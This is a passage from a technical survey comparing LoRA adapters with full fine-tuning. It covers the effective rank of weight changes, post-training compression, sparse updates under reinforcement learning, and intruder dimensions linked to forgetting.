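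If RL mostly reweights existing behaviour, rank-1 adapters could match full fine-tuning even if they can learn much less, because the pretrained model and the rewards would limit both methods alike. Yue and colleagues found that SimpleRL models solved fewer problems than their base models when both were given many attempts. Those models were fully fine-tuned, so an adapter's limits cannot have caused the loss.

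If RL instead builds new abilities out of familiar steps, then small updates can do more than elicit existing abilities. One change that makes a common step more reliable can help with thousands of problems, so a new ability need not require many parameters. A stricter test of the adapter would compare adapter ranks on problems that the model never solves in, say, a thousand attempts before RL. The comparisons of rank-1 LoRA and TinyLoRA with full fine-tuning do not isolate such problems.

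## What the trained weights show

Full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in every direction at once. If its changes were low-rank anyway, LoRA's restriction to low-rank changes would do no harm. Researchers can check by subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the difference, ΔW. They usually find that ΔW has high rank but that much of it can be removed with little effect on test scores.

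### The rank of full fine-tuning's changes

The exact rank of ΔW counts every direction with a nonzero strength, or singular value, however small, so researchers prefer measures of effective rank. One measure counts how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to add up to 90 percent of the energy, which is the sum of all the squared singular values. The stable rank is the energy divided by the largest squared singular value. An entropy measure is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum. It equals the exact rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

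These measures can disagree widely. Suppose ΔW has one singular value equal to 10 and 99 equal to 1. Its exact rank is 100, the entropy measure gives 88, and 81 directions hold 90 percent of the energy, but its stable rank is only about 2.

Biderman and colleagues applied the 90 percent measure to Llama-2-7B during continued pretraining on code. After 0.25 billion tokens, the weight changes already had ranks 10 to 100 times those developers usually choose for LoRA, and the ranks rose with more training. The ranks were higher in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last. In one query matrix of width 4,096, the singular values of the change fell off much like those of the pretrained matrix, which needs about 2,000 directions to reach 90 percent.

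However, a matrix of that size filled with independent random numbers needs about 2,100 directions, and Biderman and colleagues also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spectrum. So the change could have such a high rank even if most of its directions had nothing to do with code.

Training can also change a matrix in directions that are absent from the data. Suppose a layer only receives the input (2, 1). Plain gradient descent changes each row of the matrix by a multiple of (2, 1), which leaves the output for the perpendicular input (1, −2) unchanged. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its first step changes each row by a multiple of (1, 1), which also changes the output for (1, −2). Over many steps, changes like this can raise the rank of ΔW without affecting the model's behavior on the data.

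Biderman and colleagues accept that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them, and that ordinary instruction tuning might give lower ranks. Later measurements suggest the ranks are still high in instruction tuning. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, reported effective ranks above 400, out of a possible 768, for RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, found that fine-tuning for 1,000 steps spread the weight change over about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B. But these numbers depend on the training method as well as the task, since weight decay alone greatly reduced the rank in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

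### Compressing a change after training

A more direct test is to cut ΔW down to a low rank and see what the model loses. Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025) did this in *PHLoRA* for Amazon's Nova models after full supervised fine-tuning. They kept the r strongest directions of each change, which gives the closest matrix of rank r, and stored the result as a LoRA adapter. The table gives accuracy on medical exam questions and the percentage of exactly correct answers to questions about financial reports.

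| Model and test | Full change | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, medical | 60.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 60.9 |
| Nova Lite, medical | 63.4 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| Nova Pro, medical | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Nova Micro, financial | 51.7 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Nova Lite, financial | 48.9 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Nova Pro, financial | 62.5 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 61.0 |

At rank 32, the adapters kept only 35 to 44 percent of the energy, yet the medical scores did not fall. Most of the change to the weights was therefore unnecessary for that test. The financial results are less clear, since compression hurt the largest model and helped the middle one. Vasani and colleagues also trained an adapter for the largest model at rank 32 from the start. It scored 54.0, about the same as the compressed one, so rank 32 may have been too low for that model on the financial test.

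The tests were also fairly easy to pass with a small change to the model. The prompts did not specify the answer format, and before fine-tuning the models scored zero or close to it on both tests. Much of what the models learned from fine-tuning, and kept after compression, may have been the answer format.

Compression gives only an upper limit on the rank a task needs, because it keeps the directions with the largest singular values, which are not necessarily those that matter most for the outputs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) notes that compressing pretrained matrices this way may discard small weights that matter because their inputs are strong. The task-weighted rank bounds for attention heads account for this, so a better choice of 32 directions might have preserved the financial scores. Even when compression succeeds, LoRA might not have found the same low-rank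 change by training.

### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) appears to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Yet in the four RL models whose ranks the paper reports, the changes averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank.

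A change is sparse if it affects few weights, and low-rank if it has few independent directions. Adding 0.001 to every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects one weight in 4,096, but the change has full rank. Adding 0.001 to every weight in the matrix is a change of rank 1, because all its rows are the same. Rank-1 LoRA can make the second change but not the first. The sparsity of RL's changes therefore can't explain why rank-1 LoRA works so well in RL.

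Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The new model solved 72.2 percent of MATH-500, compared with 69.8 percent for the original run, and about 90 percent of its final weights matched those from the original run. They needed a complete training run to find out which weights to train, so the method does not yet save computation.

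The sparsity seems to depend more on the training text than on RL itself. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, as RL, but it left only about 7 percent of the weights unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that should change by 0.00003 keeps its stored value. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object to Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 0.00001, which can miss real changes to very small weights. Using a test suited to the format, they found that RL left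 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites an experiment in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers eliminated the sparsity.

Rounding can raise the measured rank too. A 2 by 2 change with four equal nonzero entries has rank 1, but if one entry is rounded to zero, the rank becomes 2. Merging even a rank-8 LoRA update into 16-bit weights could make the stored change look almost full-rank. The near-full rank of the stored changes is therefore weak evidence that RL used that many directions.

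Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one query matrix, an average of 58 percent of the weights that changed in at least one run of a pair changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. RL mostly didn't change the weights that contribute most to the pretrained matrix's strongest directions, but supervised fine-tuning did. Restricting RL to those weights gave the worst results of the subsets they tried, so a subspace that suits supervised training can be a bad choice for RL. This may be why PiSSA, which starts its adapters from the strongest directions, failed in Yin and colleagues' RL comparison.

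### One direction in reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest direction of RL's change to each weight matrix and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. On average, the resulting models reached about 99 percent of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy. Models trained on example answers, including answers from a stronger model, needed many more directions.

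Cai and colleagues say this recovers over 99 percent of the gains from RL, but their measure is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the RL-trained model's, which includes what the model could do before training. If RL raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent and the compressed model scores 79.2, it has 99 percent of the accuracy but 96 percent of the gain. If RL raises accuracy only from 76 to 80, the same score represents 80 percent of the gain. The result is still strong evidence that one direction per matrix can produce most of the improvement from RL.

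The strongest direction can matter this much even when the weight change has almost full rank. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), RL's changes have one strong direction and many weaker ones. The weaker directions considerably raised the reward on training problems but did not improve test performance, so full fine-tuning used its extra freedom mostly to fit the training set. This fits the finding that rank-1 LoRA can match full fine-tuning in RL.

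### The rank LoRA uses

LoRA often uses only part of the rank a developer allows. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained RoBERTa models on three language tasks with ranks from 1 up to the full width of the matrices, choosing the best learning rate each time. The stable rank of the updates grew much more slowly than the allowed rank. At full width, LoRA can represent any change that full fine-tuning makes, but it often did not approach the same solution, so the difference must come from training.

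*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) used the entropy measure and found the same pattern on mathematics, instructions in Hausa and a mixture of subjects. As the allowed rank rose, LoRA used a smaller share of it, especially in the late layers.

Part of the shortfall comes from the constant a in LoRA's multiplier a/r, where r is the adapter's rank. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained adapters on RoBERTa-base with r = 768, the model's full width. The updates had effective ranks below 50 when a = 8 and above 100 when a = 2r, still far below the 400 of full fine-tuning. An experiment that increases r but keeps a fixed may therefore barely increase the effective rank, in which case a lack of improvement would be weak evidence about whether the task needs a higher rank.

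An adapter that leaves some of its rank unused may still be able to use it. The tasks in these studies may have needed few directions, and adapters made good use of higher ranks in Tan and colleagues' memorization tests. Stable rank also overstates how much rank is unused when one direction dominates, as in the example where 100 directions gave a stable rank of 2.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score with noticeably different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular directions of each fine-tuned matrix with those of the pretrained one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Among the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix, they looked for "intruder dimensions", whose similarity to every pretrained direction is below a threshold such as 0.5. An intruder dimension has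 to be a mixture of many pretrained directions. In a 4,096-dimensional space, an equal mixture of all of them has a similarity of only 1/64 to each.

Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, they appeared mainly at ranks up to 16. Higher learning rates produced more of them, and when LoRA's scaling factor α was fixed at 8, they appeared at every rank. LoRA trains a product of two matrices, A and B. Freezing A and training only B produced far fewer intruder dimensions, so they result partly from training the product, not from low rank alone.

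The RoBERTa models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning had similar task accuracy but did not compute the same function. Full fine-tuning generally caused more forgetting, measured by the increase in loss on pretraining text. Since the fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruder dimensions, these can't be the only cause of forgetting. But among rank-8 LoRA adapters trained on MNLI at different learning rates, forgetting rose almost steadily with the number of intruder dimensions (rank correlation 0.97), while accuracy did not. At the highest learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

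Larger updates could cause both intruder dimensions and forgetting, which would explain the correlation. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. In a rank-8 adapter trained to recognize duplicate questions, weakening it by 30 percent removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Weakening a neighbouring pretrained direction instead made forgetting worse. But intruder dimensions can also encode what the model has learned. In a rank-16 Llama-2 adapter for mathematics, weakening them by 70 percent removed 46.5 percent of the forgetting but also cut accuracy by 15 percent.

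Intruder dimensions accumulate when a developer trains a model on one task after another and merges each adapter into the weights. After six tasks, models trained with LoRA had lost more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned models, and those trained at the lowest ranks had lost the most. So although LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, it can cause more over a series of tasks.

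Xie and Alanwar calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder dimension. They assume that the update's strongest direction is random relative to the pretrained ones. For a square matrix with singular values σᵢ, the update's largest singular value must then exceed

1 / (the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all i)

where z is slightly larger than the largest σᵢ. For a large matrix of random numbers, this threshold is about half the largest singular value. Across 18 adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82 percent of matrices. That is less impressive than it sounds, because assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold does equally well. But the formula needs no measurements of the trained adapter's thresholds, and it was also good at predicting which matrices would have intruder dimensions.

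Full fine-tuning avoids them because it spreads its change over hundreds of directions, and the strongest new one typically had less than 1 percent of the strength needed to reach the threshold. LoRA has to put a comparable change into at most r directions, so each is much stronger.

Whether LoRA crosses the threshold depends heavily on the model and the settings. With the same training recipe at rank 256, intruder dimensions appeared in none of the adapted matrices in OLMo-2, 8 to 17 percent in Qwen and Llama, and 91 percent in Mistral. Xie and Alanwar then retrained the Mistral adapter at half the learning rate, which reduced the share to 27 percent. Perplexity on Wikipedia text increased by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems was 68.8 percent instead of 64.6. Both runs used the same rank, so most of the forgetting in the first run came from an overly strong update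 rather than the limit on rank.
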